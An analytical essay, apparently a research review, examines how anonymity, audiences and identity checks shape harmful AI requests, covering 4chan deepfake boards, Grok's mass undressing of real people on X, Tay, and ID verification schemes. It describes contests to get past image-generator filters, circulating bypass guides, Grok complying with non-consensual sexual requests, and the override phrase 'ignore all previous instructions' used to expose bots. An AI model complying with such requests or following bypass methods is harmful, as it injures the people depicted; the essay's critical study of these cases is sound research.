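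A better test is possible because many questions go unanswered. Researchers could compare named posters who got help with those who asked similar technical questions but got none, and see which of them later shared images. The result would still apply only to people who choose a name when names are optional, and they probably want recognition more than most visitors do.

### Praise, rules and competition

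For *High risk, small platforms* (2026), Oehmig read 4chan discussions about making these images and counted keywords in 7,616 posts. Users often called makers "wizards" (the word and its short form appeared 777 times), and some openly offered praise and adoration in exchange for a picture. Others justified the practice by arguing that women who post photographs of themselves have consented to it or deserve it.

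This is useful evidence of the norms that members would follow under the social identity model (SIDE), but much of the praise came from people who wanted something, so some of it may have been flattery.

Members' reactions to tools suggest that they also respect skill. Medeiros and colleagues found that 89.7% of reactions to customized models members shared were positive, while 30% of reactions to links to commercial services were negative. A newcomer who wants the group's respect therefore has a reason to learn, even if a paid service would take less effort.

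Makers can also influence what other people ask for. Cui and colleagues identified 61 named accounts that had each posted at least five items of non-consensual sexual imagery. Together, these accounts posted 4,981 of the 24,105 items in the study, and the busiest posted 780. That is a large share for 61 accounts, but nearly four-fifths of the items came from other posters. Most of those posters were unnamed, and nobody knows how many there were.

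Six of the ten busiest makers opened threads with conditions for requests. One refused celebrities and accepted only people the requester knew in real life. Some asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, and said that more detail would improve the chances of getting a picture. These conditions give a man who would have asked for a picture of an actress a reason to ask for one of a colleague instead, and to identify her to strangers. This could be escalation, but people who wanted celebrities could also have gone to another thread, leaving those who already had a colleague in mind.

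Requests rose sharply across the image board when its busiest maker opened new threads. Cui and colleagues conclude that makers drive demand, but some people may have saved their requests until he appeared. The researchers also found that 17 of the 61 makers gave technical advice, which they describe as cultivating new makers, but they didn't track the people who received it.

Competition played a clearer role in the sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports that the network-analysis company Graphika traced them to a 4chan forum where users treated getting past the filters of commercial image generators as a game. For weeks, users had been holding daily competitions to produce sexual images of prominent women, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge,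 Report Says* (2024). The pictures moved to Telegram and then to X, where one stayed up for 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says*.

The 4chan game fully qualifies as adversarial prompting. The daily contest helps explain why players kept trying after refusals, but not why they accepted the goal of making sexual images, since a contest can also have a harmless goal, as HackAPrompt did. Nobody recorded what the players had been making before the game began, so we can't tell whether it led anyone to make sexual images who wouldn't have otherwise.

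Sexual image-making on these boards continued after users no longer had to get past filters. *Abusing Athletes* (López G.) describes users making sexual images of five Olympic athletes during the 2026 Winter Games. By then they were using customized models on their own computers, partly because mainstream companies had tightened their restrictions. This suggests that beating the filters was not the main attraction, although the people who enjoyed that challenge may have left while those who wanted the images stayed.

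### From celebrities to classmates

MrDeepFakes, an earlier forum, had rules that 4chan lacks. It opened in 2018, after Reddit banned a forum for sexual deepfakes, and became the best-known site of its kind. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had about 43,000 videos in late 2023. Members had accounts, and makers could earn a "verified" badge by proving their skill and avoiding warnings from moderators. The site allowed only celebrities as targets, which it defined partly by follower counts, such as 100,000 on Instagram.

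Moderators enforced this rule weakly. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 271 (14%) fell far short of the site's threshold, including 38 Guatemalan newscasters. One buyer asked for a video of his own partner. A verified maker apparently supplied it, and the moderators left the request up.

On the 4chan request board in 2026, 55.8% of items showed people who weren't celebrities. Cui and colleagues contrast this with 4.7% in earlier studies but don't give a source for that figure. It may be a misreading of Han and colleagues' finding that 95.3% of targets were women, which leaves 4.7% who weren't. The 14% figure is a better comparison, although it counts people rather than images.

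The 55.8% is uncertain too. The celebrity-recognition software was right for 88 of 100 test images. If every mistake was a celebrity it had missed, the true share of non-celebrities would be about 44%. The requests are stronger evidence, because 74.75% of them were for non-celebrities, and the same correction would still leave well over half.

The two forums differ in their rules, anonymity and tools. MrDeepFakes restricted who could be targeted, gave makers a reputation to protect and relied on older tools that needed many pictures of a person's face. Newer tools can work from a single photograph, so a classmate is now nearly as easy a target as an actress. Cui and colleagues attribute most of the shift to these tools and to a format in which users request what they want instead of choosing from what makers publish.

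The demand for fake sexual images predates the easier tools, though those tools surely matter. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, note that people were asking for such images on the same 4chan board when making one meant using ordinary photo-editing software. Of 1,000 opening posts they read from threads started there between late 2024 and September 2025, 86.1% asked for non-consensual sexual imagery made with AI, mostly of private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

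The board may therefore have long attracted people whose requests MrDeepFakes officially turned away. If so, the forums differ partly because their rules sorted people by what they already wanted. To measure the effect of the tools, researchers would need to follow the same board from before the tools arrived.

People can now get the tools without using a forum. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for imitating particular people, with nearly 15 million downloads. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96% targeted women. Commercial sites are even easier to use, and their customers may never meet an educator or earn a stranger's praise. An article from USENIX, a computing association, describes some sites that pay partners commissions of up to 50% for promoting them.

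### A new law and a closed forum

On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. MrDeepFakes shut down about a week later, saying that a service provider had cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined what happened next on 4chan and two other forums, whose names they withheld.

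They used the synthetic control method. For each forum section that hosted non-consensual sexual imagery, they combined activity from the forum's other pornography sections, weighted to closely match that section's activity before the vote. They then measured how much the section's activity differed from this combination after the vote.

| Forum section | What they counted | Average weekly difference after the vote |
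|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 (could be chance) |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 (could be chance) |

The law and the closure clearly didn't cause activity on these forums to collapse. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also conclude that the two events caused the increases, which is harder to accept. Interest in AI images was already growing, and a comparison with ordinary pornography sections can't show how fast it would have grown without the two events. On Website A, the rise began in March, before the vote. 4chan was offline for much of the second half of April, and a result like the one found there would occur by chance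 about one time in ten.

The closure may also have sent people to the other forums, which would be selection rather than escalation. But migration by known makers probably doesn't account for all the extra contributors on Website A, who add up to about 2,600 over 23 weeks, because only 1,880 people had uploaded videos to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. Some of the others may have been viewers who had started to post, but many could have been returning members, since "newly active" meant only that someone hadn't posted for two months.

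The study is also a weak test of what the law can do. Its data end in September 2025, eight months before websites had to remove images on request. One 4chan user asked that autumn whether anyone had been arrested, and another said no. Federal agencies used the law to seize two websites' domain names in June 2026, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). Users may respond differently once they expect enforcement.

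### How much does anonymity explain?

Cui and colleagues think that anonymity lets 4chan users harm others with less fear of being held accountable. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and anonymity can't explain differences between two anonymous groups. In the discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied, the software labeled 6,098 posts as requests for celebrities and only 190 as requests for private individuals. On the request board, most requests were for private individuals. The true gap is probably smaller, because Medeiros and colleagues analyzed only text, and when someone posts a photograph with just the word "please", the text doesn't identify the woman. Still, the two groups seem to want different things even though they have the same rules on anonymity.

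Medeiros and colleagues report that most harmful posts came from anonymous users and see this as a gap in accountability. But nearly all posts in the discussion were anonymous, so the anonymous share of harmful posts needs to be compared with the anonymous share of all posts.

| Kind of 4chan post | Share without a name |
|---|---|
| All posts | 95.7% |
| Teaching | 90.1% |
| Targeting private individuals | 93.2% |
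| Sharing generated images | 94.5% |
| Referring to minors | 97.1% |
| Requesting celebrities | 99.2% |

Teachers and makers were slightly more likely than other posters to use a name. A name lets people get credit for their work, which is of little use to someone who only wants a picture. These names are pseudonyms, so the comparison can't show how the same people would behave if others knew their real names. But it suggests that a lasting pseudonym, which seemed to improve comments at the Huffington Post, won't restrain people in a group that admires the harmful behavior.

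Requesters may also be less anonymous than they feel. 4chan records its users' IP addresses. If a man posts a private photograph of a coworker, with her name and how he knows her, she has a good chance of working out who he is.

Some members think about being caught. Medeiros and colleagues found experienced users directing others to private groups on an encrypted messaging app, where they shared images they considered too extreme or legally risky for 4chan. One said the law didn't technically cover those groups. Like the jailbreakers who hid prompts from companies, these users were planning ahead, which counts against deindividuation. They had also decided what to share before they looked for a safer place, much as some of the abusers Revealing Reality interviewed became anonymous only after platforms banned them.

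## What changes when an AI is asked for harmful things in public?

On anonymous image forums, people ask strangers for sexual pictures of women they know. On X (formerly Twitter), a user can make a similar request to an AI system in a public reply. The picture then appears in the thread, where anyone can see it, including the woman.

An audience could discourage requests for harmful things, because most people would be ashamed for their friends or employer to read them. It could also encourage such requests, because a shocking picture gets laughs and replies. Earlier experiments found both effects. People who reported coin flips lied less to a person than to an online form, but some opponents of racism wrote more harshly when their own side could identify them.

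### Shame or applause

Whether an audience deters or encourages a harmful request depends partly on whose approval the user wants. Suppose a man sees a colleague's holiday photo and considers replying to ask an AI to undress her. He will probably keep quiet if he thinks about her friends reading it. But if he has in mind friends of his own who would find it hilarious, he may ask because they are watching, even though he wouldn't have bothered in private.

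People can make public requests without revealing who they are. Someone who posts under a pseudonym that their colleagues don't know can enjoy the audience's approval and avoid most of the shame. Their followers may also expect them to keep being outrageous.

Users also learn from what others seem to get away with. Someone who scrolls past twenty such requests can see that the system granted them all and that the accounts are still open. People who disapprove often say nothing, so the thread can make the behavior look more accepted than it is. Seeing a request refused or a user punished could have the opposite effect. In the Halloween study, children usually took a single candy if the first child in their group did.

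### Tay

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Users, some of them organizing on 4chan, provoked it into posting racist messages and praise for Hitler. Microsoft withdrew it within a day and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. In some of the worst posts, Tay was only repeating what a user had told it to say.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a good example of an audience creating demand for harmful output. Users could have typed Nazi slogans themselves, but they wanted a Microsoft product to post them in front of the world. Much of the output would therefore have been worthless to them in private.

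The chatbot case is a poor example of escalation because the people who came from a forum to provoke it had chosen their goal before their first message. Others may have started with harmless questions and joined in after seeing the results, but nobody followed individual users to find out.

### Grok and the image-editing release

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence). Musk also controls X, where users can mention Grok in a thread and get a public answer. xAI gave all users image generation and editing in December 2025, according to a lawsuit described in Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the editing feature to December 29. Users could then ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many asked it to undress them.

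Much of this probably didn't require adversarial prompting. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. The first wave is therefore better evidence of what people ask for when a model has few restrictions than of adversarial prompting.

Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X warned at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. But users could see that Grok was still granting the requests. X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical limits on undressing people on January 14.

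The restrictions left gaps. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app was still generating undressed images of real people after January 14. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Guides to getting around the limits circulated publicly. The Virginia lawsuit also alleges that Musk's companies were slow to act when users openly traded jailbreaks.

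### What have regulators done?

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Britain's regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on January 12, and the European Commission opened one on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. French police searched X's Paris office in February. In May, Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that the prosecutor had asked judges to place Musk and his companies under formal investigation.

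Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had announced a decision by early December 2026. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties concerning illegal content. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), lists no findings on those duties, but Ofcom promises an update there before the end of the year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats the Commission's case as still open and notes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws on November 23.

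British law also treats public and private requests differently. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that an AI image shared on a social network counts as user content, as if a person had made it. A chatbot that talks to only one user at a time can fall outside the law if it doesn't search multiple websites and can't produce pornography.

Almost all of these cases are against the companies, but a user deciding whether to ask for a picture may care more about what happened to other users. In July, xAI sued a 67-year-old man in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualize images of adults and children. 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026) calls it unusual for an AI company to sue one of its own users. xAI says it also takes action against accounts and notifies the police. But people reading a thread are much more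 likely to notice a picture than to learn that its requester later lost an account.

### How many images?

The best-known estimate, about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the center used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images. It judged 12,995 (65%) to be sexualized and applied that share to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made.

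| Source | Period | What it counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times (2026) | Nine days | Posts with sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3.0 million |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27, 2026 | Conversations in which a user explicitly asked for non-consensual sexual imagery and Grok made it | About 3% of 50,041 |

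The first two estimates agree fairly well. The center estimated that almost 2 million images showed women, close to the newspaper's deliberately cautious figure. Chance error in a sample of 20,000 is less than one percentage point, so classification mistakes matter more.

The center also estimated that about 23,000 images sexualized children. Vergnolle gives this as a minimum, but the estimate is based on only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could have made it about 4,500 too high or too low.

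The 3 million figure covers sexualized images regardless of consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the center didn't examine the prompts or original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves.

That is also why the drop from 65% to 3% in the table doesn't show that the restrictions worked. The last row uses a much stricter definition, and nobody has applied it to images from early January.

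### What did people ask for after the restrictions?

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok. They took small batches of its latest replies at random times throughout the day, which gave a roughly random sample. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the images were still available in 50,041 of those.

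A language model flagged 2,643 of these conversations as containing a request for non-consensual sexual imagery that Grok had fulfilled. One researcher checked each one and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users described the person in the picture as themselves. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

The true share could be higher, because nobody checked most of the conversations that the model had cleared. Judging by the published accuracy figures, the model missed about one case among the 100 cleared conversations that the team checked. If it missed cases at the same rate in the rest, the total would be about 2,000, or 4%, though one miss is too few for a reliable estimate. The study also covers only requests that produced an image, so it doesn't measure how often Grok refused.

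The daily rate was mostly in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above 6%. Grok was therefore still regularly posting non-consensual images publicly weeks after X announced its limits.

About 81% of the targets appeared to be women. The model labeled 22.7% of targets as private individuals, but a check found that its labels for people's public roles were right only 52% of the time. Fontana and colleagues think that figure of 22.7% is too low, because the model probably put some private people in other categories. It could also have labeled some public figures as private, and the human checkers often disagreed about who counted as private.

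If the figure is roughly right, private individuals were less common targets on X than on the 4chan request board, where most requests were for people who weren't celebrities. Shame could explain part of this, since publicly asking for a picture of a coworker is riskier than asking for one of an actress. But the studies defined their categories differently, and X also shows its users many more photographs of famous people.

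Some requests seem to have been jokes for other readers. Donald Trump was the third most common named target, and Musk was also among the most common. One user wanted Trump in a gothic bunny costume. Ridicule of this kind makes more sense with an audience, though the study didn't record users' motives.

### Repeat requesters and copying

The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, about 4% of those that had asked Grok for an image.

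| Accounts | Number | Confirmed cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case each | 669 | 669 | 43.8% |
| Two or more cases | 170 | 857 | 56.2% |
| Nine most active (included in the row above) | 9 | 309 | 20.2% |

A small group therefore produced much of the imagery, as with the heavy users in other chat logs. The real concentration is probably greater, because the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's replies, and many users who appeared to have requested such images once may have done so regularly. If, for illustration, the sample included one in ten of everyone's conversations, a user who had obtained ten such pictures would have a 39% chance of appearing in the data exactly once and a 26% chance of appearing more than once.

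Fontana and colleagues didn't report whether the 170 repeat requesters asked for more explicit pictures over time, or whether they had started with harmless ones.

The researchers describe the abuse as incremental, with users gradually turning ordinary pictures into sexual ones. This suggests escalation within a conversation, but they measured the kind of edit. About 60% of cases involved more revealing clothing, 54% a sexualized outfit and 42% the removal of clothing. Three-quarters combined at least two kinds of edit, but this doesn't establish escalation because a user can ask for a new outfit and a new pose in one message.

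At least one user made requests step by step, asking for a more sexual pose after being dissatisfied with Grok's first picture. It is hard to count such cases from these data because the conversations averaged only 2.9 posts, typically some context, a request and Grok's reply. A long series of edits could appear as several separate conversations, or the sample could have missed most of it.

The study doesn't analyze whether people copied each other within threads. Counting similar requests under the same photo wouldn't be enough to show copying, because the photo may have given several people the same idea independently. Researchers could instead compare what other people asked for after Grok granted a first request with what they asked for after it refused a similar one. If more people joined in after Grok granted the request, that would be good evidence that users respond to seeing others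 succeed. This comparison would require complete threads, including the refusals.

### Would they have asked in private?

These studies cannot show whether the audience increased or reduced harmful requests, because they include no comparable private requests.

Asking in public was also unusually convenient. Fontana and colleagues explain that someone who wanted to make and spread such a picture used to need a suitable tool, a photo to upload, a private place to generate the image and somewhere to post it. On X, a user can do all of this with a single reply under the photo. Users may have chosen this method because it was easy, with little thought about who would see the result. Even if shame stopped many people from asking, convenience could have attracted enough others to hide that effect.

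The January restrictions don't help separate these explanations. Within a week, X excluded nonpaying users and added technical limits while governments were threatening action. The remaining users had also given the company payment details. Any change in requests could have come from a different mix of people, greater fear of punishment or more refusals.

The company could test the audience effect by keeping the button in the same place and randomly making Grok's replies visible either to everyone or only to the person who asked. It would need to tell users who would see the reply before they typed, keep the same safeguards in both conditions, and count requests whether or not Grok granted them. More harmful requests in the private condition would suggest that shame deters users more than applause encourages them. The balance could differ between real-name and pseudonymous accounts, so the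 company should report their results separately.

In *99% of Publicly Shared AI Chats are Safe, New Study Finds*, Aharon describes a study of 13,455 conversations that users had shared through services such as ShareGPT. The study, by the AI security company Knostic, found no policy violations in 99.06% of them and only one successful jailbreak. Aharon, a psychologist, attributes the result to people presenting themselves well when others might see their conversations, and concludes that transparency can itself make AI use safer.

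But people usually decide to share a chat after it has ended, so an audience can't have restrained them while they were typing unless they already planned to share it. The rate of safe chats may be high just because people kept the embarrassing ones to themselves.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of all chats contain a violation. If people share one in 100 of their harmless chats and one in 500 of the others, the proportion of shared chats with a violation would be

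(5% ÷ 500) ÷ (5% ÷ 500 + 95% ÷ 100) ≈ 1%.

The shared chats would look 99% safe even if the possibility of an audience had no effect on what people typed. Aharon acknowledges that private conversations could look different. This is less of a problem for requests to Grok in a thread, because they are public as soon as users post them, although users can delete them later.

### Exposing suspected bots

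Some people use adversarial prompts in public to protect others. Political campaigns and governments can use language models to run social media accounts that pose as ordinary people. A user who suspects such an account may reply by telling it to ignore its instructions and do something absurd, such as give a cupcake recipe. If the account posts a recipe, everyone reading can see that it is probably automated.

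*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) argues that getting bots to reveal themselves in public is a form of peace building. Large numbers of hostile posts can make people think an opposing group is united against them. Exposing some of the posts as automated weakens that impression without removing anyone's speech. The method depends on an audience, because a bot that reveals itself in a private message leaves everyone else deceived.

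These users may want attention as much as the people who provoked Tay did. Both groups try to make an AI system break its instructions in public, but their audiences approve of different things. This fits SIDE's emphasis on group norms, but the same pattern would also appear if protective people and provocateurs had found different audiences.

Day and colleagues make an argument but present no data on how often the method works or whether it calms anyone down. Their best-known example, a screenshot of an apparently pro-Russian account producing a cupcake recipe, is unverified. People might fake such screenshots for applause, and a human account owner might post a recipe as a joke.

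They also think a mistaken accusation does little harm, because a real person would just be confused. That is reasonable for a single reply, but a person with unpopular opinions who gets hundreds of them may feel that a crowd is mocking them and refusing to treat them as human. As models improve, more bots will ignore the prompt, and readers may then take the lack of a recipe as proof that a bot is a person.

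## What would linking AI access to identity change?

People misbehave more when they don't expect to be held accountable, so linking AI access to identity seems like an obvious remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI now ask some users to prove their identity or age.

Identity checks could reduce harm even if they don't make anyone more cautious. A company that knows its users can keep a banned person out, or offer a less restricted model only to people who need it. Most of the psychological evidence isn't relevant to these uses.

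### Who has to show ID now?

Neither company demands ID from everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for it. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may be asked when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. The user photographs a physical government ID and may also have to take a live selfie. The images are held by Persona, an outside verification company, rather than by Anthropic, but Anthropic can view the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal.

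A new privacy policy followed on July 8. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that it lets Anthropic ask for proof of age or identity "in certain circumstances". A spokesperson said this applied to a small group whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic's help page covers more situations, so flagged accounts are probably not the only ones checked.

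OpenAI started with organizations that build software on its models, requiring a government ID from April 2025 to unlock advanced models (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can verify only one account or organization. OpenAI won't manually override a failed check, but people who fail keep the access they already had. It may also occasionally ask ordinary users for ID, and it makes no exceptions (OpenAI, *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*).

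In January 2026 OpenAI began using software to estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the signals the software uses, including the general topics people discuss, the times of day they are active and how long they have had an account. An adult misclassified as under 18 can accept extra restrictions or prove their age to the verification company Persona with a selfie, an ID or both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

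The strictest checks cover the riskiest capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Any paying customer can use Fable, but Anthropic automatically sends many questions about hacking or biology to weaker models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. People can use Mythos only after Anthropic approves their application. Since October 6, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered security professionals three levels of access. OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak, has two levels.

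| Access | Who can apply | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | ID, business records for organizations, and a description of their security work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Also background checks and evidence of professional testing |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Also proof of authority to test critical systems, such as power grids |
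| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Proof of identity and details of their planned work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations only | A further review of the organization and its work |

Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. On December 15 it will also tighten the login rules for Defense Access, which will make stolen passwords and access keys less useful. Neither company appears to have published figures on whether its users' requests became less harmful after it introduced any of these checks.

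### What can a company do with a name?

Knowing who its users are could help a company deter misuse, enforce bans, identify people with a legitimate need and assist investigators. Being identified could also change how users see themselves. The psychological evidence is mainly relevant to deterrence and self-image, since bans, vetting and investigations can work without changing what a user wants.

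Some evidence suggests that identifying people deters misconduct. Anonymous children took more Halloween candy than children who had given their names, and swearing fell among frequent posters on a South Korean forum after the country required identity checks. But a paying chatbot user has usually already given the company a name and card number, so an identity check adds little unless he used false details or had never thought about the company's records. The effect should be larger on free services that ask only for an email address. It may also fade, since someone who verified his identity in March may not be thinking about it when he types a threat to a colleague in November.

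Users also need some idea of what will get them into trouble, as the cheating game with hidden rules suggested. After an ID check, users know that the company can identify them, but they may still not know which requests it will act on.

A ban achieves little if the banned person can open a new account within minutes, as owners of "burner" accounts on social media do. OpenAI's limit of one verified account or organization per person makes that harder. Lasting bans could matter a good deal because a few people often cause much of the harm, as on Grok. But the company has to notice those people and decide to act. The requests to Grok were public, so X could have seen them without checking anyone's ID.

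OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) argues for sorting users by need. A request to find vulnerabilities in some code could come from the code's owner, who wants to fix them, or from someone planning to break in. Both may use the same words, so a company that looks only at the words has to help both or refuse both. Vetting users gives the company other evidence.

The help a model gives can differ greatly between access levels. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models carried out advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model for Red customers, completed 95.0% of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so verification gave them almost no extra help with these requests.

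Vetting suits only requests that some people have a good reason to make. No job requires making sexual pictures of a colleague without her consent. For requests like this, a company can use identity only to deter or ban the person asking, or to help the police find them.

Companies can also sort people by their behavior without asking for ID. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

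A verified name, which companies can hand over when the law requires it, may help investigators, though they can sometimes manage without one. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) describes how the security firm CrowdStrike looked for the person behind a series of attacks on South Korean banks. He had left folders containing his AI chat histories open on the internet. According to CrowdStrike, the folders also included a request for a CV that listed the results of the attacks. Still, the firm could say only with moderate confidence that he might be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. A verified name would have helped, unless he had used someone else's.

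The evidence on self-image is the weakest. Experiments have given little support to the idea that identifying people restrains them by making them more self-aware, but self-categorization theory suggests that identity checks may affect which group people identify with. A penetration tester (someone organizations pay to attack their systems and find weaknesses) has to document her qualifications to get access. That may remind her that she belongs to a profession with rules about whose systems she may attack. Someone else may resent the same requirement and feel more loyal to people who get around it. Nobody seems to have tested either idea on AI users.

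### What do other forum members learn?

Suppose a man who posts on a jailbreak forum under a pseudonym must now show the chatbot company his passport. He is still anonymous to the other forum members, and the group's norms are the same. The members still can't tell his employer what he posts, and they will admire the same prompts as before.

As the strategic part of SIDE would predict, he might stop running risky prompts on his verified account but keep collecting and praising them. He could also test them on a model at home and post the results, and the other members would see no difference.

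An ID check could still affect the group indirectly. A few persistent members supply a disproportionate share of the jailbreaks shared on forums, so there would be fewer new ones if companies could permanently keep those people off their AI systems. But checks could put off casual members first, which would leave newcomers among more extreme members, as a forum ban can.

To remove peer anonymity, a service would have to show users each other's names. The evidence on whether this improves behavior is mixed, and a private chat has no other users to see the name.

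### Four designs

A company doesn't have to choose between passports for everyone and no checks at all.

| Design | What the provider learns | Can a ban last? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID for everyone | Every user's name | Yes, unless the person borrows or buys another identity | Millions of harmless users bear the cost |
| ID only for risky capabilities | The names of people who apply | Yes, for those capabilities | People can still misuse the ordinary model |
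| Lasting pseudonyms | What one account has done over time | Only if new accounts are hard to get | Reputation means little in a private chat |
| Credentials that prove one fact | The fact, such as being an adult | Only with an added feature that recognizes returning users | Police can't get a name from the credential |

The advantage of asking for ID only for high-risk uses, such as attacking computer systems, is that nobody has to show a passport to get help with a cover letter. But many harmful requests don't need special capabilities. Ordinary models can write a threatening message, and many image tools can undress a person in a photograph, so a company that relied on this design would still need good safeguards on everything else.

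Lasting pseudonyms seemed to improve comments at the Huffington Post, but a chatbot user in a private chat has no audience and so no reputation to protect. The user may still fear a ban, which could mean losing a paid subscription or years of saved conversations. Pseudonyms should help more on public services, unless the audience admires harmful behavior, as on 4chan.

The least familiar design is a credential that proves one fact about someone, such as that they are an adult, a licensed doctor or a real person, without revealing their name.

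### How can someone prove one fact without giving a name?

An ordinary age check with a driver's license also reveals the person's name and address. OpenAI's arrangement with Persona reduces what OpenAI learns, but Persona still receives the ID. A credential based on a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else, separates the ID check from the chatbot altogether.

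1. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks the person's ID once.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number. The issuer gives the phone a digital certificate that covers both the secret and the person's date of birth, without learning the secret. It signs the certificate in a way that anyone can check but nobody else can forge.
3. When the person opens the chatbot, the company asks for proof of age and sends a fresh random number.
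4. The phone uses the certificate, the secret and the random number to calculate a proof. The proof shows that the phone has a validly signed certificate with an early enough date of birth. It doesn't contain the certificate, the date or the secret.
5. The company checks the proof using the issuer's public key, a number that the issuer publishes for this purpose. It learns that the user is an adult and nothing more. Nobody can reuse an old proof, because the random number changes every time.

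A method called Schnorr's protocol lets you prove that you have a secret without showing it. The example below uses small numbers to make the method easy to follow, and all its results are remainders after division by 23.

Suppose the phone's secret is 7. The phone calculates 2⁷ = 128, divides it by 23, and gives the company the remainder, 13. To prove that it has the secret behind 13, the phone picks a random number, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8. The company replies with a random challenge, say 4. The phone calculates 3 + 4 × 7 = 31. The remainders of powers of 2 divided by 23 repeat every 11 steps, so the phone subtracts 22 and sends 9.

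The company then checks whether 2⁹ and 8 × 13⁴ leave the same remainder. Both leave 6, so the proof is valid. The phone never sent the secret, 7, and the random 3 disguised it in the answer. To pass without knowing the secret, a person would have had to guess the challenge before sending the 8. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trial and error, but real systems use numbers far too large for that. Proving that a certificate is valid takes a more complicated calculation, but it can use the same pattern of commitment, challenge and answer.

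The company can also use the 13 to make a ban last. If the phone always uses the same secret, the company will get 13 every time the person returns, and can block that number without learning the person's name. A second company could use 3 as its starting number instead of 2, and would get 3⁷, which leaves a remainder of 2. The two companies couldn't tell that 13 and 2 belong to the same person.

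This works only if the issuer gives each person just one secret. Otherwise a banned user could get another certificate and return as someone new. A personhood credential is a certificate that shows only that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one. The issuer also needs a way to restore access for people who lose their phones without erasing their bans.

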